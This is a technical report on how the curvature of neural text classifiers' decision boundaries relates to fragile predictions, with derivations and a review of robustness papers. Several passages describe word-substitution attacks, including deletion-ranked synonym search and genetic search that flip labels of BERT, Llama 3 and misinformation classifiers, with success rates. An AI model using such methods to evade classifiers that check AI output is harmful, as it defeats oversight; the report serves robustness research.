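# Decision-Boundary Curvature and the Fragility of Text Classifiers

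## Text classifiers, their boundaries and what makes a prediction fragile

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories into world, sport, business and technology. Companies also use classifiers to check what their chatbots say. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) gives the example of a bank that wants to check every reply for anything a customer could take as financial advice. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to assign labels from labelled examples. In many of them, swapping one or two words for near-synonyms can often change the label, even though a human reader would judge the text the same way.

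A neural classifier represents each text as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and divides that space into regions, one for each label. The boundaries between regions can be flat or curved. One proposed explanation for fragile predictions is that when a text lies near a strongly curved part of a boundary, a small shift in its position may be enough to move it into another region and change its predicted label.

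### From words to a label

In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) ran a review from IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, through a recurrent network, a type of model that processes words one after another. The reviewer had fast-forwarded through the "tedious" bits of a "very ordinary movie". The network labelled the review negative, with a probability of 99.42 percent.

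To get there, the model first replaces every word with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that it looks up in a table. These vectors are the word embeddings, and the space they live in is the embedding space. Laid end to end, the vectors of a whole text make one long vector x. A 40-word review with 300 numbers per word is thus a single point with 12,000 coordinates. The layers of the network then turn x into one score for each label, also known as a logit: here f_neg(x) and f_pos(x). A formula called the softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to one:

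$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The label with the highest score also has the highest probability, and it becomes the prediction.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. The margin function F is the gap between the predicted label i and a rival label j:

$$F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$$

With two labels, a probability of 99.42 percent corresponds to F = ln(0.9942/0.0058), or about 5.14. As F shrinks the prediction becomes less certain, and at F = 0 the two labels tie. The decision boundary is the set of all points where that happens:

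$$B = \{x : F(x) = 0\}$$

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for image classifiers, and it applies unchanged to text. With more than two labels, an input with two tied scores lies on the decision boundary only if those scores exceed all the others.

How F changes as x moves is a matter for its derivatives. The gradient collects the slopes of F along each coordinate:

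$$\nabla F(x) = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

It points in the direction in which F rises fastest, so the opposite direction is the quickest way down towards the boundary, at least at first. The slopes themselves can change along the way, and the input Hessian records how fast they do so. It is a square table of second derivatives:

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_j \, \partial x_k}$$

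In machine learning "the Hessian" more often means second derivatives with respect to the model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the text moves. For a small step δ, the two quantities together give an estimate of the new margin:

$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(x) + \nabla F(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

An example with made-up numbers shows why the last term might matter. Suppose F is 2 and initially falls at a rate of 1 per unit moved in some direction. If the slope never changes, the boundary is 2 units away. If the second derivative in that direction is −1, F falls faster and reaches zero after about 1.24 units. If it is +0.4, the descent levels out and F never gets below 0.75. The first-order approximation is the same in all three cases. The second derivative here describes how F bends along the path, which is different from how the boundary itself bends.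 The exact formula for the boundary's curvature, in the next section, uses both the gradient and the Hessian.

### Changing a word

Meng and Wattenhofer changed only one word in the review, from "tedious" to "wordy". The probability of the negative label dropped from 99.42 to 40.21 percent, so F went from 5.14 to about −0.40 and the prediction became positive.

They also list how far the review was from the boundary before and after the swap. They measure these distances from the single text vector that the recurrent network produces after the last word, a much later stage than the word embeddings. For the film reviews they list, F is almost always about 2.1 times the distance, and a flat boundary would give such a constant ratio. (The one exception is the distance after "wordy", which is printed as −1.89 although the probability implies −0.19, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.)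 The same boundary can still be curved in embedding space, because the network between the two spaces is not linear, so a statement about curvature means little unless it specifies the space.

The swap is a word-substitution attack. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes the usual procedure as a loop of two steps. The attacker first finds the word on which the prediction depends most, for example by deleting each word in turn and noting how far the probability falls. The attacker then tries synonyms in that position, keeps the most damaging one and, if the label has not changed, moves on to the next word. This requires no access to the inside of the model. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) instead uses a genetic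 algorithm to search for sets of word replacements that minimise the gap between the two class scores, which is F. In its best case, this attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 percent, but it changed nearly twice as many words as the methods it was compared with.

These attacks succeed often. On IMDB reviews, the deletion method that Belde and colleagues used as a baseline overturned 98 percent of the correct predictions of a classifier built on the language model Llama 3, changing about 7 percent of the words. Against DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, the rate was 70 percent, though it rose to 95 percent on Yelp reviews. Some newer systems are more robust to rewording. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a language model that returns a decision with a probability instead of text. Synonyms and paraphrases that didn't change the right answer overturned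 at most 9.1 percent of its correct decisions, while repeating the same request overturned 0.17 percent. The tasks and the checks on meaning differ too much for a direct comparison with the film-review figures, but success rates near 100 percent are clearly not inevitable.

### Three meanings of "fragile"

It is natural to call the "tedious" review fragile. In the literature, that word, or an equivalent such as "vulnerable" or "attackable", can refer to at least three quantities, and a text can be fragile by one and not by another.

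Boundary distance is the most geometric of them. It is the length of the smallest change in embedding space that alters the label:

$$d(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{label}(x+\delta) \neq \text{label}(x)\}$$

The change δ can be in any direction and can lead to a point that matches no word. A vocabulary of 30,000 words occupies only 30,000 points in a continuous space, so the nearest point across the boundary almost never corresponds to a text.

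The flip rate is the share of randomly chosen substitutions of one real word for another that change the label, whether or not the new text keeps its meaning or makes sense. In *Geometry matters*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020) test against random substitutions of this kind when they rank texts by the Fisher eigenvalue, which a later section covers.

Attack success asks whether a search for meaning-preserving edits finds one that changes the label. One success among thousands of candidates is enough.

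A toy example shows how the three can differ. It has three reviews, and only one word in each may change. Word vectors have just two coordinates, so everything can be drawn on paper. Each review has ten possible replacement words and a straight-line boundary.

| Word that may change | Boundary distance | Replacements across the boundary | Is one of those a synonym? | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
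| "dull" | 0.2 | 0 of 10 | no | no |
| "slow" | 2 | 1 of 10 | yes | yes |
| "loud" | 2 | 6 of 10 | no | no |

The "dull" review is by far the closest to the boundary, yet no edit can flip it, because all ten replacements lie on its side of the boundary. The "loud" review has the highest flip rate, but every flip comes from a word that changes the meaning. An attack succeeds only on the "slow" review, which has a low flip rate and is ten times as far from the boundary as "dull". All three boundaries are straight, so the positions of the available words are enough to make the three measures rank the reviews differently, even without curvature.

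Real classifiers behave similarly. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify film reviews, then tried replacing each word of each review with every word in BERT's vocabulary. In about 16 percent of the pairings of a review with a vocabulary word, the word changed the label in at least one position. A random swap at a random position would change the label less often. Yet their attack, which changes one word and requires the result to stay similar to the original, succeeded on 93.5 percent of reviews. For news stories, the corresponding figures were 9 and 82.7 percent.

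The two measures of fragility can move in opposite directions. When Xu and colleagues retrained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on film reviews with random word changes mixed in, the share of flipping pairs in the test set fell from 27.3 to 21.9 percent, but the success rate of their attack rose from 73.2 to 92.2 percent.

Another difficulty with attack success is that it depends on the attack, not only on the text and the model. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) defined how attackable a text is as the smallest change in meaning, by an automatic measure, that a given attack needs to flip the prediction. They then ranked the same texts under two common attacks, TextFooler and BAE. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.03 to 0.17, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When four attacks were tried on film-review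 sentences, each alone flipped between 61 and 85 percent of the correct predictions, and 96 to 98 percent were flipped by at least one. So if a text resists one attack, another will probably succeed. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' different rules for choosing admissible words, which seems right.

An attack reported as successful may not have preserved the text's meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) changed the label in 97 percent of their attempts on classifiers that detect misinformation. Human raters who checked a sample of the edited texts judged that only 7 percent kept the original meaning, while 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The sample was hard because nearly all of it targeted a model specially trained to resist attacks, and the method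 allowed deletions as well as swaps. Still, some of the successes reported in the literature are closer to label changes found by a determined search through arbitrary edits.

### The hypothesis, in two forms

This report examines the hypothesis that high curvature marks texts that are easy to push across a decision boundary. People who cite this hypothesis usually mean one of two claims.

The first claim, which is about models, is that a classifier with less curvature is more robust than one with more. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) rely on it in *S-GBT*, where they train text classifiers with a penalty on second derivatives, expecting "smoother decision boundaries and more stable predictions". For images, Paiton and colleagues report that adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, makes boundaries both flatter and farther from the data. This result fits the claim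 but also shows why the claim is hard to test. When distance and curvature improve together, the extra distance could account for all of the gain in robustness.

The other claim is that, for a fixed model, the individual texts that are fragile are those near a highly curved stretch of the boundary. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from a similar premise, that adversarial texts "reside near decision boundaries in regions of high curvature". Their experiments instead measure how far a text's internal representation shifts when they mask a word. The experiments also concern texts that an attack has already altered, which need not resemble ordinary texts that would be easy to alter.

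The claim about models and the claim about single inputs do not imply each other. If a training method halved the curvature near every text and doubled every boundary distance, robustness would improve and the claim about models would appear to hold. But the texts would keep the same order of curvature, and that order might be unrelated to which of them flip. Conversely, curvature could identify the fragile texts within each model without showing which of two models is more robust. Testing the claim about single inputs requires comparing texts under the same model that differ in curvature but are roughly the same distance from the boundary, because a small change can flip a text close to the boundary whatever the boundary's shape.

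## What the curvature of a decision boundary is

Comparing texts in this way requires a number for how sharply the boundary bends at a given point, called the curvature. The curvature of a circle is one over its radius. Someone who walks once around a circle of radius R covers a distance of 2πR and turns through 2π radians, so their direction changes by 1/R radians per unit of distance. A circle of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5, a circle of radius 100 has 0.01, and a straight line has 0. For any other smooth curve, the curvature at a point is that of the circle that fits the curve most closely there.

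### A formula for the boundary

A decision boundary in embedding space is a surface with thousands of dimensions that can bend by different amounts in different directions. To measure the bending in one direction, take a point b on the boundary and a unit vector v tangent to the boundary at b. The plane containing v and the line perpendicular to the boundary at b cuts the boundary along a curve. The circle that best fits this curve at b shows how much the boundary bends in the direction of v.

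The radius of the circle follows from the derivatives of the margin function F. The gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary. It points to the text's side, because F is positive where the classifier prefers the text's current label. Now move a short distance t from b in the direction v. This usually leaves the boundary slightly, so move a further distance s along the gradient to get back to it. F is zero at the start and at the end, and the gradient has no component along v, so to second order

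$$s\,\|\nabla F(b)\| + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\, v^{\top} H v = 0$$

where H is the Hessian of F at b. Over the same step, a circle of radius R departs from its tangent line by about t²/2R. Writing s as ½κt² therefore gives the curvature κ:

$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|\nabla F(b)\|}$$

Goldman (2005), in *Curvature formulas for implicit curves and surfaces*, derives the same formula for plane curves by calculating how fast the perpendicular turns. With more than two labels, each pair of labels has its own F and boundary, so a news classifier with four labels has six boundaries. The nearest boundary to a given text is usually the relevant one.

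With the minus sign, κ is positive when the boundary wraps around the text and negative when it bends away. Paiton and colleagues also use this convention, but Hughes (2003), in *Differential Geometry of Implicit Surfaces in 3-Space*, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, leave the minus sign out. Fawzi and colleagues write that the average curvature near unaltered images is negative, but their table lists it as positive for 97 and 94 percent of such images in two networks. So it is unsafe to copy a sign from a paper without checking it. The sign also depends on which side of the boundary the text is on, since a stretch that wraps around a text on one side bends away from a text on the other.

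Here is an example with two dimensions. Put the text at the origin and let

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 2 - x_2 - 0.1\,x_1^2$$

The boundary is an arch over the text, and its nearest point to the text is (0, 2). The gradient there is (0, −1), which has length 1 and points down toward the text. The Hessian has −0.2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The direction along the boundary is (1, 0), so vᵀHv is −0.2 and κ is 0.2, the curvature of a circle of radius 5. Farther along the arch, at (5, −0.5), the Hessian is the same, but the gradient is longer and the boundary runs diagonally, so the curvature is only about 0.07. If the last term of F were +0.1x₁², the boundary would be a bowl that opens away from the text, with a curvature of −0.2 at (0, 2).

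The radius of 5 could not have been smaller than the distance of 2. Paiton and colleagues point out that, at its closest point to an input, the boundary can curve around the input only with a radius greater than the distance between them. If it curved more tightly, the neighboring points on the boundary would be closer to the input than that point.

F can bend while the boundary stays flat. For example, if the made-up margin from the previous section that reached zero after 1.24 units depends only on x₂, it is 2 − x₂ − ½x₂², and the boundary is the straight line x₂ = 1.24. The Hessian is not zero, but F bends only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Since v has to lie in the boundary, vᵀHv is zero, and so is the boundary's curvature.

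### Thousands of directions at once

The shape operator combines the curvatures in all directions into one linear map. Let N be the gradient of F divided by its length. For a direction v in the surface, the shape operator returns minus the rate at which N changes as one moves along v. As a matrix it is

$$S = -\frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|}, \qquad P = I - N N^{\top}$$

where P removes whatever part of a vector is perpendicular to the boundary. The eigenvectors of S that lie in the surface are the principal directions, and their eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. The largest and smallest of these are the extremes over all directions, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of the principal ones. In a space with n dimensions there are n − 1 of them, so for the 40-word review with 12,000 coordinates there are 11,999.

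The mean curvature is their plain average. Goldman gives a formula for it in three dimensions that needs no eigenvalues, and in n dimensions it becomes

$$\bar\kappa = \frac{N^{\top} H N - \mathrm{tr}\,H}{(n-1)\,\|\nabla F\|}$$

where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. An average can hide a lot. A saddle with principal curvatures of 1 and −1 has a mean of zero. If the boundary near the 40-word review had a curvature of 1 in ten directions and were flat in the rest, its mean curvature would be 0.0008. A ranking of texts by mean curvature may therefore look quite different from a ranking by the largest principal curvature.

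Paiton and colleagues argue that projecting the Hessian with P, as the matrix formula above does, gives wrong answers. They compute the shape operator differently, by solving for one coordinate of the boundary as a function of the others. Their evidence is a test on spheres, whose curvatures are known. One of the formulas they test comes from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) and is the same as the one above except for its sign. Its average error on a sphere of radius R in n dimensions is 1/(nR) in every case listed. This is exactly the error to expect if n − 1 eigenvalues are correct and the remaining one, for the perpendicular direction, is zero. That zero is not a curvature of the surface, and the formula is correct once it is dropped.

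The curvature comes out wrong if P contains the gradient itself instead of N, as in the formula that Fawzi and colleagues print. In the sphere test, a formula of this kind was off by as much as 150,000 where the true curvature was 0.1. The printed version may be shorthand, since Poole and colleagues write P the same way but specify that their symbol stands for the vector of length 1.

### The largest ball that fits

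A newer definition, meant specifically for classifiers, uses no derivatives. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, take a point on the boundary and find the largest ball that touches it there and lies entirely within one label's region. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius, r(b). Then they look for the smallest such radius along the whole boundary B, and one over that radius is the curvature:

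$$\kappa_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{\inf_{b \in B} r(b)}$$

A flat boundary has zero curvature because it leaves room for balls of any size. If the boundary consists of spheres of radius R that are far enough apart, its curvature is 1/R, which is also the magnitude of every principal curvature.

In other cases the two definitions disagree. Suppose one label's region is a strip of width 1 between two parallel flat boundaries. No ball inside it can have a radius above 0.5, so the ball definition gives a curvature of 2, although neither boundary bends. The ball definition also gives a curvature with no sign, and it gives only one value for the entire boundary between two labels, set by the spot that forces the ball to be smallest. It can't rank texts by the curvature near them, because a text near a flat stretch gets the same value as a text near the sharpest bend.

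The global measure of curvature is useful for proving theorems because no principal curvature anywhere on the boundary can exceed it in size. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes for its theorem that, within some distance of the input, slices of the boundary stay inside a disk of a given radius. This condition covers more than a single point but excludes distant parts of the boundary.

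### What changes the curvature and what does not

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 makes it far more confident. With two labels, for example, a margin of 2 becomes 20, which raises the probability from 88 percent to almost 100 percent. The boundary doesn't move, and its curvature stays the same because the Hessian and the length of the gradient both grow tenfold, so the factor cancels. Goldman makes this point for any positive constant, and adds that a negative one reverses the sign of the curvature. For two labels, the curvature is also the same whether F is a gap between scores or a gap between probabilities. Switching from one to the other multiplies the Hessian on the boundary by a constant, which cancels, and any term added to the Hessian lies along the gradient, where v has no component.

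Stretching the embedding space changes the boundary's curvature. Doubling every coordinate halves the curvature everywhere, while uneven stretching changes it by different amounts at different points. For example, a circle of radius 1 has a curvature of 1 everywhere, but doubling its width turns it into an ellipse with a curvature of 2 at the left and right ends and 0.25 at the top and bottom. If a model's embeddings were stretched this way and its first layer undid the stretch, every text would keep its label and probability. But the curvatures at two texts' nearest boundary points, equal before the stretch, could then differ by a factor of eight.

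Curvature depends on the coordinates used to measure it, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to explain fragility by curvature. Within one model, all texts share the same coordinates, though these may not be the best ones to use. Comparisons between models are riskier because their embeddings can differ in scale. Multiplying the curvature by the distance to the boundary cancels a uniform change of scale, but not an uneven one.

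A decision boundary can be curved in one layer and flat in another. Poole and colleagues found that, in networks with random weights, some principal curvatures of the boundary grow exponentially with depth when measured in the input space, even though the same boundary is flat in the output layer.

The formula seems to fail for some networks. Many image classifiers use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a network contains only ReLUs and linear layers, its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases, like the surface of a cut gem. The Hessian is zero on each piece and doesn't exist at the creases, so the curvature is zero almost everywhere. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, acknowledge that analytically the curvature is "everywhere either zero or undefined".

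They report curvatures for ReLU networks anyway, using finite differences, which means comparing gradients at nearby points and dividing the change by the distance between them (the step size). In effect, this measures a smoothed version of the boundary, and the result depends on the step size. If the boundary turns by 0.1 radians at a crease, the estimated curvature is 0.1 with points 1 unit apart on either side of the crease, and 10 with points 0.01 units apart. A curvature for a ReLU network thus means little without the step size. Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training their networks with a smoother function, the ELU, which they found had little effect on accuracy. BERT uses another smooth function, the GELU, so the curvature formula applies to it directly.

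### Other quantities called curvature

Most research on robustness that mentions curvature means the curvature of the loss or the scores, not the decision boundary. According to Sun (2025) in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, this is because second derivatives of the loss and scores are relatively easy to compute, whereas the boundary has no simple expression.

Some researchers use the input Hessian of F directly. Jetley and colleagues average it over boundary points near many images and call its eigenvalues principal curvatures, a usage they describe as "somewhat relaxed". They do not project the Hessian onto the surface or divide it by the length of the gradient. By this measure, the straight boundary of 2 − x₂ − ½x₂² would have a curvature of size 1.

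In research on how networks learn, curvature usually means the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights, which can change even when the decision boundary doesn't. For example, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 in a ReLU network and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every score, and therefore the boundary, the same. But it changes the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights.

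Detectors of machine-written text, such as DetectGPT, rely on yet another kind of curvature. They compare the log-probability that a language model assigns to a passage with the log-probabilities of slightly reworded versions. Passages that the model wrote tend to be near a local peak, so rewording lowers their log-probability more than it does for human writing. This is the curvature of the model's log-probability, not of a classifier's decision boundary.

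The input Hessian of the loss is the easiest to confuse with boundary curvature, because it really does contain it, mixed with something else. For two labels, let z be the score of the correct label minus that of the other. When the prediction is right, z is the same as F. The probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid of z, and the usual loss is L = −ln p. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

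$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p)\,\nabla z = -(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

Both p and ∇z vary with the input. Differentiating once more, with the product rule, gives

$$\nabla^2 L = p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^{\top} - (1-p)\,\nabla^2 z$$

The term with ∇z∇zᵀ depends only on how steep the score is. (For two labels, it is the Fisher matrix, and a later section covers its largest eigenvalue.) Bending enters only through ∇²z. If the score is linear, ∇²z is zero and the boundary is flat, but a steep enough score can still make the loss Hessian arbitrarily large.

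In the arch example, p is 0.5 at the boundary point (0, 2). Steepness contributes 0.25 to the loss Hessian in the direction across the boundary, and bending contributes 0.1 in the direction along it. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 0.25, the same as it would be if the arch were a straight line. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the two contributions to 25 and 1, but the boundary's curvature stays at 0.2.

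It is possible to get the boundary curvature back out. For a direction v in the surface, the steepness part vanishes, and at a boundary point, where p is 0.5, what remains is

$$v^{\top}\,\nabla^2 L\; v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla z\|\,\kappa(v)$$

This requires the Hessian at the boundary, but studies that use the loss Hessian often compute it at the input, where the model's confidence also affects the result. For the "tedious" review, with a probability of 99.42 percent, the factors p(1 − p) and 1 − p are both about 0.0058, compared with 0.25 and 0.5 on the boundary. Unless the score is very steep or bends very sharply at the review, the loss Hessian there will be small, whatever the shape of the boundary one word away.

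## Whether a curved boundary is easier to cross

The argument that curvature makes texts fragile rests on three premises. The first is that bending brings the boundary closer to a text, and the second is that it lets a wider range of changes reach the boundary. The third is that these effects are large compared with everything else that makes a text fragile. Otherwise, curvature would matter but would not help anyone find fragile texts.

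### The distance to the boundary

The simplest estimate of a text's boundary distance treats the margin F as a slope of constant steepness:

$$d \approx \frac{F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|}$$

With F = 1 and a gradient of length 0.5, the distance is 2. The estimate is exact if F is linear. If the slope changes along the way, a second derivative corrects it. Write g for the length of the gradient and c for the rate at which the descent steepens, which is minus the second derivative of F along the path. F then reaches zero where F − gt − ½ct² = 0, so

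$$d \approx \frac{g}{c}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2cF}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

In the example, the distance falls from 2 to 1 when c = 1. When c = −0.1, the descent gradually levels out, and the distance rises from 2 to 2.76.

Curvature in the classifier's score along the direction perpendicular to the boundary can halve the distance to the boundary, even if the boundary itself is flat.

Much of the theoretical case for low curvature concerns a similar correction. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) assume that the loss is quadratic near an input and derive a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Their bound is the formula above with the loss in place of F and the rise in loss needed to reach the boundary in place of the margin. Here g is the length of the loss gradient and c is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. An upper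 bound has the same form but uses only the part of the gradient that points in the most curved direction. Both bounds shrink as the curvature grows, with the other quantities fixed.

The two bounds coincide when the gradient points in the most curved direction. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43, and it rose to 0.90 after a few rounds of adversarial training. Two random directions would give about 0.02. This alignment makes the bounds tighter, but much of the curvature in them is then across the boundary rather than along it.

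In a linear classifier, the loss is curved even though the score and the boundary are not. With two labels, a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 0.5, the true distance to the boundary is 2. A first-order estimate from the loss gives 2.83, and the second-order formula reduces this to 2.05. The text looks closer in the second estimate because the curvature of the loss corrects most of the error that came from using the loss, not because the boundary is curved.

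*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this problem with a lower bound based on the Hessian of the margin function F. Two scores can each bend strongly without weakening the bound, as long as their difference stays nearly straight. If F bends little around a text, the boundary can't be much closer than the first-order estimate, but if F bends a lot, the boundary may be closer, farther away or exactly at the estimated distance.

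### Around the nearest point

Once the shortest distance from an input to the boundary is known, the boundary's curvature at the nearest point doesn't change it, because curvature describes only how the surface continues from there. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) make the same point in a footnote to their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, saying that how easy an input is to fool depends on its distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. They add that in neural networks, the directions in which attacks succeed do seem to be those in which the loss is strongly curved.

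Curvature does change how soon other directions reach the boundary. Put the text at the origin and let the boundary be the parabola x₂ = 1 − ½κx₁². Its nearest point is (0, 1), with curvature κ, and a path at an angle θ from the shortest one meets the boundary after a distance t given by

$$t\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,t^2\sin^2\theta = 1$$

| Angle from the shortest path | κ = −0.8 (bends away from the text) | κ = 0 (flat) | κ = 0.8 (wraps around the text) |
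|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 60° | never | 2 | 1.17 |
| 90° | never | never | 1.58 |

At 60 degrees, a flat boundary is 2 units away. Positive curvature shortens this to 1.17. With negative curvature of the same size, the path never crosses the parabola, though it may cross a real boundary farther out, because a real boundary is a parabola only near the point of contact. At 30 degrees the three distances are much closer together. Fawzi and colleagues (2016) prove limits on this effect for boundaries of constant curvature. The limits grow with κd tan²θ, where d is the shortest distance, so curvature can change the distance a lot in directions far from the shortest path but very little in directions close to it.

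Of the three meanings of fragility, boundary distance therefore stays the same, at 1 in every column of the table. The flip rate could change considerably, because a random change is rarely close to the shortest path to the boundary. Attack success could also change if none of the permitted edits is close to that path.

The sign of the curvature determines whether a text is easier or harder to flip. A random change is more likely to flip a text with κ = 0.8 than one beside a flat boundary, and less likely to flip a text with κ = −0.8. Any score that discards the sign, for example by squaring the curvatures or taking the largest absolute value, ranks these two texts equally, so it could show no relation to the flip rate even if curvature had a strong effect.

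### The limit on positive curvature

The parabola also shows where the limit from the previous section comes from, that a boundary wrapping around the text can't have a radius of curvature below the distance at its nearest point. The squared distance from the origin to a point on the parabola is

$$1 + (1-\kappa)\,x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\kappa^2x_1^4$$

This distance is smallest at x₁ = 0 as long as κ is at most 1. If κ is 2, moving to either side of x₁ = 0 shortens the distance, and the nearest points are (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5), both 0.87 away. The curvature at these points is only 0.38, which corresponds to a radius of curvature of 2.6. Increasing κ further would move the nearest points again.

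Bending did bring the boundary closer here, from a distance of 1 to 0.87. But the curvature at the nearest point is 0.38, less than half of the 0.8 in the table, where the boundary was farther away.

Because of this limit, positive curvature can be as high as 10 at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, but no higher than 0.1 at a distance of 10. The texts with the highest positive curvature will therefore tend to be close to the boundary, which makes them fragile anyway. So curvature could correlate with flip rate even if the boundary's shape made no difference. The product κd is a better measure for ranking texts because it can't exceed 1 at any distance, but it's still necessary to compare texts that are equally far from the boundary.

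Negative curvature has no such limit. A very large negative value describes a thin spike of another label's region that points at the text. An attacker who can move in any direction needs only to find the tip, but nearly all random changes miss it. Paiton and colleagues find little support for spikes as a general explanation of adversarial images. In their networks, the boundary stays close to an image throughout subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, and its distance grows smoothly as they add dimensions. They also find both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point they examined, and the average tends to be negative near images in ordinarily trained networks. The boundary therefore usually wraps around the input in some directions and bends away in others, so the effect of curvature on fragility depends on which directions a change can take.

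### Random directions in a large space

In two dimensions, a random direction can easily be 60 degrees off the shortest path to the boundary, but in the 12,000-dimensional embedding space of a 40-word review, it is almost perpendicular to that path. The typical cosine of the angle between them is 1/√12,000, or about 0.009. If a flat boundary is 0.5 units away, a typical random path that heads toward it must travel about 55 units to reach it. Half of all random paths lead away from the boundary and never reach it.

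A small mean curvature has a large effect over such distances. Suppose the boundary has a curvature of 1 in ten directions and is flat in the rest, which gives the mean curvature of 0.0008 from the previous section. If this shape continued far enough, a typical random path would cross the boundary after about 25 units instead of 55, and even a path that initially heads away from the nearest boundary point would cross after about 47. The shortest distance to the boundary would still be 0.5. The calculation extends a local shape to at least 50 times the distance at which anyone measured it, which is its weak point.

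The 2016 theorem of Fawzi and colleagues makes the comparison between random and worst-case changes precise. Choose a random subspace with m of the n dimensions, and let an attacker look for the smallest label-changing step within it. They call this semi-random noise. If m = n, the attacker can take the shortest path and needs a step of length d. If m = 1, only one random line is available. Let d_S be the length of the step in the subspace. For two labels, the theorem has the condition

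$$\kappa_{\text{ball}}\,d \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{n}$$

where κ_ball is the ball-based curvature from the previous section. If the condition holds, then with high probability

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}} \;\le\; \frac{d_S}{d} \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and the desired probability, and both approach 1 as m grows. For n = 12,000 and m = 300, the step in the subspace is about 5 to 10 times the boundary distance with at least 80 percent probability.

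The condition is strict. In this example κd must be below 0.004, but it was 0.8 in the right-hand column of the table. For a single random direction and the same probability, κd must be below about 0.000000015, which means the boundary must be practically flat. Because κ_ball covers the whole boundary, one sharp bend far from the text is enough to violate the condition.

The theorem shows that a nearly flat boundary behaves like a flat one, in that inputs resist random noise far better than worst-case changes. It doesn't show that curved boundaries are fragile, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of this. Before Fawzi and colleagues simplify the limits on d_S, both contain a term in κ that lowers the lower limit and raises the upper one. More curvature therefore allows d_S to be either smaller or larger than the flat value, as expected, since κ has no sign.

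They tested the √(n/m) rule on four image networks, with 1,000 images each and subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full space. The average step was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction in every case. They take this as a sign that the boundaries have little curvature, which is reasonable for the average image. But an average can't show whether the images that deviate from the rule are the ones near curved boundaries.

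### One change for many inputs

Universal perturbations provide stronger evidence that curvature helps an attacker. A universal perturbation is a single, fixed change that alters the label of most inputs it is added to. An attacker who uses one can't follow each input's shortest path to the boundary, so the boundary's shape should matter here.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suppose that there is a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary wraps around most inputs. A vector in that subspace then meets the boundary early for one input after another. If every input is at distance 1 and the curvature in the subspace is at least κ by their measure, a random vector from it changes the label of all but a fraction δ of inputs once its length reaches

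$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

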